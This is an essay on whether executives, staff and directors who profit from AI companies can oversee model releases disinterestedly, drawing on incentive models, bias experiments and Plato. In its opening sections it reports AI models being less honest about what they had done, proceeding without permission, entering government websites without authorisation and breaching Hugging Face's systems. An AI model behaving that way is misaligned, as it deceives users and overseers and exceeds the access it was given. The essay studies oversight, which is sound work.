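# Whether the people who run and profit from AI can oversee it disinterestedly

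## The overseers of AI companies and what pays them

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly decide for themselves whether a new system is safe enough to release. Their executives, directors and employees make that decision, and most of them gain if the system succeeds. This conflict of interest is much older than AI. Plato asked what wage a ruler should draw, and the same problem arises whenever a client pays its own auditor.

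An *operator* is any person or company that runs an AI system and gains from its success, including executives, owners and staff with shares. An *oversight role* carries the power to set safety thresholds, judge test results, and approve, delay or stop a system. In late 2026, operators fill most oversight roles in the AI industry.

Suppose a company faces an ordinary decision of this kind. In ten days it plans to release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In one safety test, the model sometimes did things that its user had not allowed. Some engineers blame the test's confusing instructions. Others expect the same behaviour once customers have the model. A better test would take six weeks, and a rival is about to launch. Someone must approve the release or delay it.

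The example is invented, but OpenAI faced a similar decision in September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had meant to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks unaided, but less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to proceed without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

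People with a stake in a launch can therefore stop one, but it is less clear how far the case generalises. Zeff called it rare. The test results had plainly worsened, whereas the harder decisions concern results that competent people interpret in opposite ways. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some instances by entering government websites without authorisation, and the industry was under pressure to show restraint. Holding the model back protected both the public and the company's reputation, so the episode is weak evidence of what the same people would do if they had to choose between the two.

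### Who can approve or delay a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Safety staff test the model and write reports on its dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company reviews the reports, estimates the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy the model (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). The company's top executives can accept or reject the recommendation. A Safety and Security Committee of directors oversees these decisions, and Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that it has the authority to delay a launch.

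Under such a procedure, the staff would write up the ambiguous test result, the advisory group would weigh it, and the executives would decide. All of these people work for the company that wants to launch. The committee could still intervene after the executives' decision.

The company also writes the procedure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had good reasons to revise it, since its newest models were approaching thresholds that the old text had treated as distant. But whoever sets the threshold strongly influences every later decision about whether a model has crossed it.

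These people have different official duties. Safety staff are supposed to find dangers and describe them accurately. A chief executive is responsible for the whole company, including its safety, revenue and survival. Directors' duties depend partly on the company's legal form. The Future of Life Institute noted in its comparison of AI developers that Google DeepMind and Meta are ordinary for-profit companies, while OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with which it offered its shares to the public, lists what its directors must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its declared public benefit, which is to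 develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

An aim of this sort, which an overseer is officially there to serve, is a *stated purpose*. It settles less than its wording suggests, because a director with a duty to balance must still decide how much revenue six weeks of further testing is worth. A stated purpose is also not always permanent. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024, and the Future of Life Institute recorded that it continued to describe itself as one in court.

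### What a delay puts at risk

The sums at stake in overseeing AI companies grew very large in 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion from its first public sale of shares, which closed in November, and a further $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies. These included Google, Microsoft and the chip makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and AMD, so some of the companies that supply the AI industry with computing power now also own part of Anthropic. The offering price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*). *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI, still privately held, was raising $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

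Three pressures come with this money, and they call for different remedies.

**Personal gain** is the easiest to see. Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold about 240 million shares, according to the company's filing (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). At the offering price of $83, each founder's shares are worth about $19.9 billion, and every $1 change in the share price changes that by about $240 million. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore 2026) puts the combined holdings of the company's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, a mean of roughly $44 million each. Early hires raise that mean, since at least 400 of them hold $100 million or more. If news of a delayed model cut the share price by a tenth, the average holding would lose about $4.4 million in value. Employees other than the founders could sell a tenth of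 their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings, so more than half of each holding would stay exposed to the share price for longer.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). If all seven keep it, each will still hold stock worth about $4 billion at the offering price. The pledge considerably weakens the motive of private enrichment, but the founders still have reason to care about the share price, because a higher price would let their gifts achieve more.

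**The company's need for funds** would put pressure on even a chief executive who owned no shares. Training and running frontier models takes so much computing power that companies commit to paying for it years ahead. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gave $417 billion for future computing and infrastructure leases, apparently a narrower count. Mowshowitz cited revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and at that pace Anthropic would need about twelve years to take in $800 billion. It has to grow quickly or keep raising money, and investors may pay less for its shares if they doubt that it will put growth first. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised this possibility about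 the company's public-benefit duty.

Anthropic needs money, but it can survive a six-week delay to one model. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand before it sold any shares to the public, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. However, it might not survive a lasting reputation for falling behind.

**Pressure from rivals** would remain even in a company with ample cash and no shareholders. An executive who cares only about safety can conclude that a delay makes nobody safer because customers will switch to a competitor's more careless product. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows for this reasoning by letting the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AiNews reported that OpenAI's own safeguards must still be more protective than the industry norm. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus,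 Anthropic refuses to slow down alone and warns investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

The argument that a company must keep up with its rivals is sometimes correct. It is also the argument an operator would find most convenient, so outsiders cannot tell whether the operator is sincere. Pressure from rivals requires different remedies from personal gain. Taking away a director's shares does not change a competitor's launch date, which only a rule or agreement that binds the competitor can do.

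### Conflict of interest

A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which a private interest could sway a judgement that a person owes to someone else, whether or not it does. The conflict comes from the person's position, so a judge who owns shares in the defendant's company has one from the start of the case, even if the ruling is perfectly fair. Pointing out the conflict is therefore different from accusing the judge of bad faith, which would require separate evidence about the judge's conduct.

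An executive with a record of honesty can still have a conflict of interest, and adding up the executive's shares is not enough to show that a release was reckless. In the release example, an engineer with $44 million in stock who blames the flawed test may be right about the test. But nobody, including the engineer, can readily tell how much the stock contributed to that opinion.

A person is *financially disinterested* in a decision if they have no money at stake in it. They may still have a career, a reputation or a friendship at stake, and any of these can also sway their judgement.

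In law, a fiduciary, such as a trustee, exercises discretion over the interests of someone who cannot adequately protect them. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies offering AI assistants are fiduciaries for people who rely on them over months, and that such a company can breach its duties even if no user is harmed. A company that tunes its assistant to keep users coming back already has divided loyalties. Fiduciary doctrine then gives it three options: eliminate the conflicting interest, neutralise its influence, or give up the role.

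Lange's argument only partly covers the decision to release a model. In it, the company has duties because it has undertaken, through the design of its product, to act for particular users, who rely on that undertaking. Many of the people whom a dangerous model might harm have never used it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which include harm to these people. Their claim on the overseer's judgement has to rest on something else, such as a company's charter, a statute or ordinary morality.

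### Principals and agents

Economists analyse delegation as a relation between a *principal*, who hands over a task, and an *agent*, who carries it out with information the principal lacks. The standard example is shareholders and managers. Problems arise only when the two parties want different things and know different things. A board could correct a slanted judgement if it saw everything its safety staff saw, and there would be no slant if the staff wanted exactly what the board wanted.

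At each step of a release, people see less of the evidence. The engineers know how often they ran the test and which odd results they set aside. The executives read a report, the directors read a summary of that report, and the public reads whatever the company publishes. Ambiguity makes this worse, because without lying, one writer can describe a disputed result as a problem with a single test and another can describe it as an unresolved warning.

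The principal also cannot wait and judge the agent by results, because good luck and good judgement produce the same evidence for years. Suppose that an ambiguous finding of this sort conceals a 2% chance of a serious accident. An overseer who approves every such model will seem right 49 times out of 50, and will have about an 82% chance of getting through ten releases without a serious accident (0.98^10).

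Directors of a public benefit corporation also act for both its stockholders and its stated purpose. When the two conflict, directors can defend almost any choice as serving one of them. Stockholders who object can sell their shares or sue, but the "humanity" named in a mission statement has no representative unless someone appoints one.

An overseer who starts with no stake in a company can still come to serve it, a process called *capture*. This can happen without a bribe. A safety team depends on the executives for its budget, computing time and promotions, and over the years it may learn which findings they welcome. A public official who needs the company's data, and may one day want a job there, can also be captured. Capture takes time, whereas a conflict of interest exists from the first day in the post, so checking an overseer's finances at appointment will reveal only the conflict.

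### Four strategies

People who design institutions have four broad ways of dealing with an overseer's private interest. The release example shows how they differ.

AI companies can remove personal financial interest by giving the release decision to someone who earns the same whether or not the model ships. Anthropic has tried an indirect version, in which financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of its board. An executive who steps aside from a single decision applies the same idea. This strategy addresses personal gain, but not the company's need for funds or the pressure from rivals. The person deciding may also understand a disputed test less well than the engineers do.

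One way to check an executive's financial interest is to set another interest against it. The executive keeps the shares, but someone else gains a reason to object and the power to do so. This could be an insurer who would pay for an accident, or an employee whom the law protects and rewards for reporting a result the company hid. No one has to be virtuous, but the objector needs access to the evidence and must gain more from objecting than from making a deal with the executive.

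Courts and boards can tie an AI operator's interest to its duty, so that the operator loses when the public does. A court can make the company pay for the damage its model causes, and a board can hold back bonuses until years after a launch. Both measures depend on someone being able to measure the harm and trace it to the decision that caused it. A company also can't lose more than it owns, and the accidents that worry people most could cost more than that.

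Or they can **select people who care about the duty** and would want the better test even if it went against their own interests. Fore reported that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who come for the work and not for the money. Caring about the duty can influence decisions that no one can measure, such as which odd results an engineer mentions. But applicants have good reason to say they care, and an interview can't show an employer how well their concern will hold up when they have $44 million in stock at stake.

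## How pay and ownership change an overseer's decisions

Whether $44 million in stock changes an overseer's decision depends on what else the overseer stands to gain or lose. A simple model makes the comparison explicit. One person must decide whether to release an AI model now or delay it by a month, which is long enough to find and repair a dangerous fault. The delay would cost this person an amount *c*, in share value, pay or the risk of dismissal. If the company releases the model at once, an accident will happen with probability *p* and cost the overseer *h*. An overseer who thinks only of money delays the release when

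*c* < *p* × *h*

The right decision for everyone depends on the same comparison, made with the total cost of the delay, *C*, and the total harm from an accident, *H*.

Suppose a month's delay costs the company $1 billion, and immediate release carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $200 billion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, twice the cost of waiting, so the company ought to wait. The overseer owns 0.1% of the shares and would lose $1 million by waiting. The company would pay for only a small part of the damage, so an accident would reduce its value by just $10 billion and the overseer's holding by $10 million. Waiting saves the overseer an expected $100,000 (1% of $10 million), which is a tenth of what it costs, so the overseer releases the model.

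Each party would start to wait when the risk of an accident reaches its cost of delay divided by its loss from an accident. This threshold is 0.5% for the public as a whole and 10% for the overseer, so the overseer wrongly releases every model whose risk falls between the two.

The gap exists because shareholders bear the whole cost of a delay but only a twentieth of the damage from an accident. If the company had to pay for all of the damage, the owner of 0.1% would stand to lose $200 million and would wait. An overseer with 1% of the shares would still have the same 10% threshold, because the cost of delay and the loss from an accident both grow in proportion to the holding.

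Taking away an overseer's shares can even make the decision worse. Suppose an overseer has no shares but has a job worth $2 million, with a 20% chance of losing it for ordering a delay. Ordering the delay costs this person $400,000 on average. If an accident would certainly end the job too, avoiding a 1% risk of one saves $20,000 on average. This overseer also releases the model, and would do so at any risk below 20%. An overseer with no shares and complete job security is likely to be too cautious. Such a person loses nothing by delaying but would be disgraced by an accident, so even a negligible risk is a reason to wait, and the public may go without a useful product.

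Most people also care about the harm itself. If an overseer would give up an amount *m* to avoid exposing others to the risk, they delay when *c* < *p* × *h* + *m*. The shareholder in the example would delay only if *m* were more than $900,000, and the employee only if it were more than $380,000.

### Paying for work that nobody can measure

The threshold model treats oversight as a single decision, but much of the work comes earlier, when staff run the safety tests and write up the results. A company can easily see whether a model shipped on time, but not how well its staff did this work.

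Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyzed what happens when an employer rewards only the measurable part of a job. They began with teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores, who may work harder but may also neglect to teach curiosity and clear writing, which the tests do not cover. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

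In the model, an agent divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The employer sees a noisy measure of the first task and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate α. The best rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The C terms describe how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome to the agent, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. In the denominator, r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measure, both of which reduce the bonus.

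The numerator matters most for oversight. Suppose another day spent on a launch is worth $10,000 to an AI company but displaces half a day of safety testing worth $15,000. The numerator is $10,000 minus $15,000, which is negative, so the company should pay no launch bonus, even if it can measure work on the launch perfectly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved a stronger result for jobs in which the unmeasured work is essential and competes with the measured work for the worker's attention. In their example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's care. If the homeowner pays a bonus for punctuality, the contractor attends only to finishing on time, and the job loses its value. If the homeowner penalises punctuality, the contractor neglects the schedule. A flat fee gives the contractor no reason to favour either task, so the contractor will divide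 attention as the homeowner asks. Flat pay is therefore best among contracts of this form, even for a contractor who does not mind risk.

The proof assumes that people will do some work without extra pay. A safety tester who worked only for bonuses would do nothing on a flat salary. The result also depends on who gives the instructions, because flat pay makes the tester willing to follow them. That helps little if they come from an executive who wants to launch.

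Fast-food restaurants provide some support for the theory. Franchise holders in the chains that Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. The franchise holders owned the long-term value of their restaurants, so they had reason to protect it. An employed manager with a large sales bonus might have let the restaurant deteriorate. An AI founder similarly has reason to protect the company's reputation, but owning the company does not provide the same reason to protect people outside it.

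Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should group easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with stronger incentives in the first. An AI company could follow this rule by paying product managers launch bonuses and safety testers flat salaries. But if it also gives shares to all its staff, the testers gain from the launch too.

### Changing the pay

A fixed salary removes the launch bonus but not the fear of dismissal, so it protects an overseer's judgement only if the job is secure. Other common reforms change the two sides of the threshold model by different amounts.

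Deferred pay reduces the cost of delay to an overseer, because a temporary fall in the share price matters less if they can't sell any shares for five years. Suppose only a fifth of the loss from a month's delay lasts that long. The delay then costs the owner of 0.1% of the company $200,000, while an accident within the five years still costs them $10 million, so the threshold falls from 10% to 2%.

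A clawback, which lets the company recover pay it has already paid out, increases the overseer's loss from an accident. If the company could also recover $30 million from this overseer, the threshold would fall to 0.5%, the right figure for the public. That match depends on the numbers chosen here and on a board that is willing and able to collect.

After the 2008 financial crisis, in which bankers had kept bonuses from deals that later failed, many banks adopted policies to delay bonuses and take back pay. In 2017 the directors of Wells Fargo, an American bank, took back pay from two former executives after regulators found that sales staff under pressure to meet targets had opened accounts customers had not requested. Investigators could count those accounts, but they might find it much harder to trace an AI accident to one person's approval, especially if the accident happened years after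 the approval or involved several companies' models.

Bonuses for safety work are subject to the multitask problem. Paying staff for each completed test gives them reason to choose quick tests, and paying them for a low number of incidents gives them reason not to report incidents. A bonus can also weaken the sense of duty it is supposed to support, an effect called crowding out.

A pledge to give wealth away can weaken the financial incentive to release without changing the threshold. Suppose the overseer has promised 80% of the shares to charity and cares only about the remaining 20%. The delay now costs $200,000 and an accident costs $2 million, so the threshold is still 10%. But the financial case for release has shrunk from $900,000 to $180,000, so a weaker conscience can outweigh it.

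| Person or arrangement | Cost of a month's delay | Loss from an accident | Waits only if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole | $1 billion | $200 billion | 0.5% |
| Owner of 0.1% of the shares | $1 million | $10 million | 10% |
| No shares, job at risk | $400,000 | $2 million | 20% |
| Owner who has pledged 80% | $200,000 | $2 million | 10% |
| Owner with shares locked for five years | $200,000 | $10 million | 2% |
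| Locked shares and a $30 million clawback | $200,000 | $40 million | 0.5% |

### Bias in judging the risk

These calculations assume that the overseer knows the probability of an accident. In practice, someone has to estimate it from ambiguous tests, and a stake in the answer can influence the estimate without the person noticing. Even an overseer with perfectly designed pay would release a model with a 0.8% risk after convincing themselves that the risk was 0.4%.

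Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and several colleagues studied this kind of self-serving judgement in a 1995 experiment based on a lawsuit, described in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006). Pairs of participants read 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a cash bonus for coming within $5,000, and the pair then had 30 minutes to settle while legal fees mounted. Some participants learned their role before reading the testimony and others afterwards.

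People who learned whether they were plaintiff or defendant before reading the evidence settled less often, apparently because they read it as partisans. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. In experiments of this type, plaintiffs' guesses about the award were on average almost twice as high as defendants', although both sides had the same documents and a reason to guess accurately.

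The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, used computers to repeat the 1995 experiment and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. They considered the replication a success, but their Bayesian analysis, which compared how well rival hypotheses fitted the results, shifted most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect.

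Listing the weaknesses in their own case made people considerably less biased. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the same lawsuit to 98 business students and asked half of them to make such a list before negotiating. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was about $21,800 without the list and $4,700 with it. The share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

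An AI company could borrow both designs. Reviewers could estimate a model's risk before learning the launch date, and an executive who favours release could write down the best reasons to believe a worrying test result. Both measures cost little. But a realistic view of their case saved the students legal fees, whereas an executive who wants to launch could treat the list as a formality.

A flat fee does not remove the bias either. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, recruited 112 people to act as buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation, with a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of a figure from neutral experts. The experts' figure was $14 million, but sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at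 $9.8 million.

Some agents received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client did well in the sale, and others hoped the client would reward them with future business. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations. The agents knew their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, but their valuations were $2.9 million above the experts'.

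Moore and colleagues concluded that accountability to a partisan mattered more than money. Their experiment supports that only for small sums. Each pay arrangement covered fewer than twenty agents and involved a few dollars, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. They did show that a person with nothing to gain from a client's success can still adopt the client's view. A safety reviewer on a flat salary who spends months helping a team prepare a launch is in a similar position.

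### When disclosure makes advice worse

When a company can't remove a conflict of interest, disclosing it can do harm. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which advisers helped other participants estimate the value of coins in a jar. When the advisers' conflict of interest was disclosed, they gave more biased advice, and the recipients did not discount it enough.

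Cain and colleagues identified two reasons why advisers give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers who expect people to discount their advice exaggerate to compensate, and some feel entitled to push their own interest because they have given fair warning. Suppose a jar holds $15, and an adviser who profits from high guesses would normally suggest $20 but suggests $25 after disclosing the conflict. A listener who subtracts $3 as a precaution guesses $22, which is further from the truth than the $20 they would have guessed by fully trusting an adviser who disclosed nothing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments.

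In his dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (which shares its title with the 2005 article), Cain explains why listeners struggle to correct for an adviser's conflict of interest. They would need to know how strongly the incentive tempts that particular adviser. Most people also assume that conflicts of interest lead to deliberate lying, so they overlook unintentional bias. Patients readily accept that conflicts affect doctors in general, but few believe this of their own doctor. Disclosing a conflict can even increase trust, because it makes the adviser seem candid.

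Researchers disagree about how often disclosure backfires outside the laboratory. Some experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms limit the damage. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure tends to work in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers with reputations to protect and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. People whom an AI accident might harm can't switch overseers, so competition for clients does not protect them.

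All of this concerns listeners who can only decide how much of the advice to believe. When an executive discloses a conflict of interest, a board can also give the decision to someone else, which it can do only if it knows about the conflict.

### From the laboratory to professionals

Moore and colleagues tested whether training and experience protect professionals from biases that affect students. Each of 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company under review had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

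That difference is modest, and the auditors' own valuations leaned the same way but did not differ significantly. But the circumstances should have made the participants careful. The consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice. The company in each case was also fictional, so it could not pay or dismiss them, as a real audit client can.

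Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier studies found similar tendencies in lawyers, who were, on average, overconfident and self-serving in their judgements of fairness when they represented a client. A field study of Pennsylvania school boards and teachers' unions linked self-serving judgements of fairness to failed negotiations. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" in explaining why professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

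Much more money was at stake in investment banking, where analysts recommended shares to the public while their employers sought fees from the companies that issued them. Cain cites research finding that "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about six to one in the early 1990s and by fifty to one at the end of the decade. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated its shares a "buy" or "strong buy". Enron had paid investment banks $323 million in underwriting fees since 1986. A rising stock market and Enron's false accounts also contributed to the optimism, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the fees.

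Experience helps only if it reveals the bias and people then correct for it. Babcock and colleagues doubted that either condition usually holds, since a lawyer who loses a case can blame an unfair judge. The overseer of an AI model gets even less feedback, because serious accidents are rare. The experiments therefore give good reason to expect bias in release decisions, but a company can't use them to estimate how large it will be.

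### A chief executive without shares

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a test of what happens when a powerful operator has no direct stake in the company. He held no direct equity and earned a salary of $66,000 in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). In October 2026 he told Vanity Fair that if the share price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*).

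Investors usually expect a chief executive to hold shares, so that both sides gain when the company's value rises (Fortune, 2024). That shared interest is a problem in someone who oversees safety, and Altman has less of it than most of his peers.

Altman has large investments outside OpenAI. In a letter asking him for documents, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited Wall Street Journal reporting that he had invested $375 million in the nuclear fusion company Helion in 2021. He later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, in a deal that would have valued the company at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Some OpenAI employees reportedly avoided an internal discussion of the proposal because they feared their comments would end up in court.

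The letter is a request for information, and the committee had made no finding against Altman. He has denied that his investments influenced OpenAI's decisions, and testified that he stays out of discussions where he may have a conflict (Outlook Business). His interest in Helion is more directly relevant to what OpenAI buys than to whether it releases a model. But faster growth at OpenAI would increase its demand for electricity, which could benefit an energy company such as Helion.

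In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer should restrict outside business most strictly for people on fixed pay whose work is hard to measure. An official on a flat salary lacks the reason that a salesperson on commission has to return to the employer's work. The model suggests that a chief executive with a small salary and no shares in the company should face strict limits on outside investments, because large outside holdings give the executive stronger financial reasons to attend to them than to the company.

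Stepping aside also works less well if colleagues share the interest. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed in court that he had stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion. Directors need to know about such ties before they can choose who should decide in Altman's place. According to reporting cited in the committee's letter, in 2023 OpenAI's directors knew too little about Altman's investments to judge how he might benefit from the company's deals, which was one reason they asked him to step down. After his return, a new board created an audit committee to review possible conflicts.

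### Whether competition leaves only profit-maximisers

Some critics of the industry argue that the market eliminates every company that gives up profit for safety. If so, better pay arrangements would achieve little. Investors and cloud companies supply the money and computing power for frontier models because they expect a return, and they can move their support to a rival. On this view, a company that regularly sacrifices profit will attract less money and fall behind, and the companies still at the frontier will maximise profit, whatever their founders intended.

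Anthropic's prospectus gives this argument some support. Mowshowitz thinks the company uses it to downplay its willingness to bear real costs for safety and to sound like a normal business. If so, Anthropic presumably expected investors to dislike that willingness. But this reading also implies that Anthropic is willing to bear those costs, which a pure profit-maximiser would not be.

A company must earn or raise enough money to stay at the frontier, but it does not have to earn as much as possible. Anthropic has enough cash to absorb a short delay. Its investors have limited power over its founders, who in Mowshowitz's reading can largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. Investors can still refuse to buy more shares, so their influence increases when the company next needs money.

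OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 is harder to interpret. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra and postponed its planned public offering. Altman said that the company wanted to prioritise safety and alignment (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*) and told Fortune that it would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). But a company that cared only about profit might have done the same after a damaging security incident. OpenAI also continued to raise money privately, so the postponement did not test whether it would accept a lasting disadvantage.

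Safety can also be profitable, since customers prefer models that follow instructions. This incentive protects the public more from frequent, visible faults than from a rare disaster. The argument from competition is therefore weak for predicting what a company will do about any single delay, but much stronger for costs that the company would bear on every model and its rivals would not.

Competition also widens the gap between the overseer's threshold and the public's. Suppose customers who leave during the month's delay never return, so the delay costs the company $3 billion instead of $1 billion. The additional $2 billion is no loss to the public if rivals serve those customers equally well. But the owner of 0.1% of the shares now loses $3 million by waiting, and would release any model with a risk below 30%. A rule that made the rivals wait as well could bring the owner's threshold back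 to 10%. Deferred pay and clawbacks would have to close the remaining gap between that threshold and the public's.

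## Plato and Aristotle on ruling without profit

Deferred pay and clawbacks are meant to make good conduct profitable, on the assumption that office-holders want money. Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, 1930), written around 375 BC, explores a more radical arrangement, in which a city's rulers receive little from it beyond their food. The work is a long conversation led by Socrates, Plato's teacher, and begins with a quarrel about whether rulers ever serve anyone but themselves.

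### Thrasymachus and the shepherd

Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, claims that justice is the advantage of the stronger. He says every government makes laws to suit itself and calls obedience to them just. Socrates points out that rulers sometimes mistakenly give orders that harm themselves. Obeying such an order is just on Thrasymachus's account but does not serve the stronger.

One of the listeners, Cleitophon, offers an easy repair: justice is whatever the stronger believe to be to their advantage. Thrasymachus turns it down. A doctor who misjudges a case is not a doctor in respect of that mistake, he says, and a ruler in the precise sense of the word never errs. This proves to be an expensive choice. Socrates asks whether a doctor in the precise sense is a person who earns fees or a person who heals the sick, and Thrasymachus has to say that he is a healer. Socrates then argues as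 follows (341c to 342e):

1. Crafts exist because other things have defects. People invented medicine because bodies fall ill.
2. A craft in the precise sense has no defect, so it has no advantage of its own to seek. Medicine seeks the good of the body, and horsemanship the good of horses.
3. A craft rules over whatever it serves, as a doctor gives orders to a patient and a pilot to sailors.
4. Ruling a city is a craft too. A ruler, in so far as he is a ruler, therefore seeks the good of the people he rules.

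Thrasymachus replies by asking whether Socrates has a nurse, since she has failed to teach him the difference between the shepherd and the sheep. He says that shepherds fatten their flocks for their masters and themselves, and that real rulers see their subjects in the same way. He argues that a just man only loses by holding office, because he neglects his own affairs, takes nothing from public funds, and annoys his friends by refusing them improper favours. An unjust official gains on every count, and people call a tyrant happy because he has stolen the whole city at once.

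Socrates answers by separating the practice of a craft from the earning of wages. Each craft has its own product, such as health for medicine and safety at sea for piloting. Doctors, pilots and builders all receive wages, so wages cannot be the special product of any one of their crafts and must come from a further craft they all practise, that of earning wages. Medicine does not become money-making when a doctor collects a fee, just as piloting does not become medicine when a pilot's health improves at sea. A doctor who works for nothing still does the patient good. In the same way, a shepherd who is thinking of dinner or the market price is thinking as a diner or a trader, not as a shepherd.

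### What the reply proves

Socrates' argument establishes the purpose of ruling, but it does not show that rulers will pursue it. By his account, a paid official practises two crafts at once, ruling and earning money, and Socrates does not say which will prevail when they conflict. If a doctor prescribes an expensive treatment that does no good, he can say that the doctor was acting as a money-maker at that moment, but this distinction does not spare the patient the expense.

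In the notes to his translation, Shorey thinks the distinction is fair, since Thrasymachus first insisted on the ideal craftsman. He also sees some truth in it, because people who are good at their work are not always good at getting paid well for it. But he observes that Thrasymachus turns from the ideal ruler to actual rulers in the shepherd speech, and an argument about ideal rulers cannot refute a claim about actual ones.

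The shepherd is also a harder case than Socrates allows. A hired shepherd works for the owner of the flock, who decides what the flock is for. Until slaughter, the owner and the sheep want much the same things, such as grass, water and protection from wolves. Years of good care therefore cannot show the sheep whether the shepherd tends them for their own good or for the owner's.

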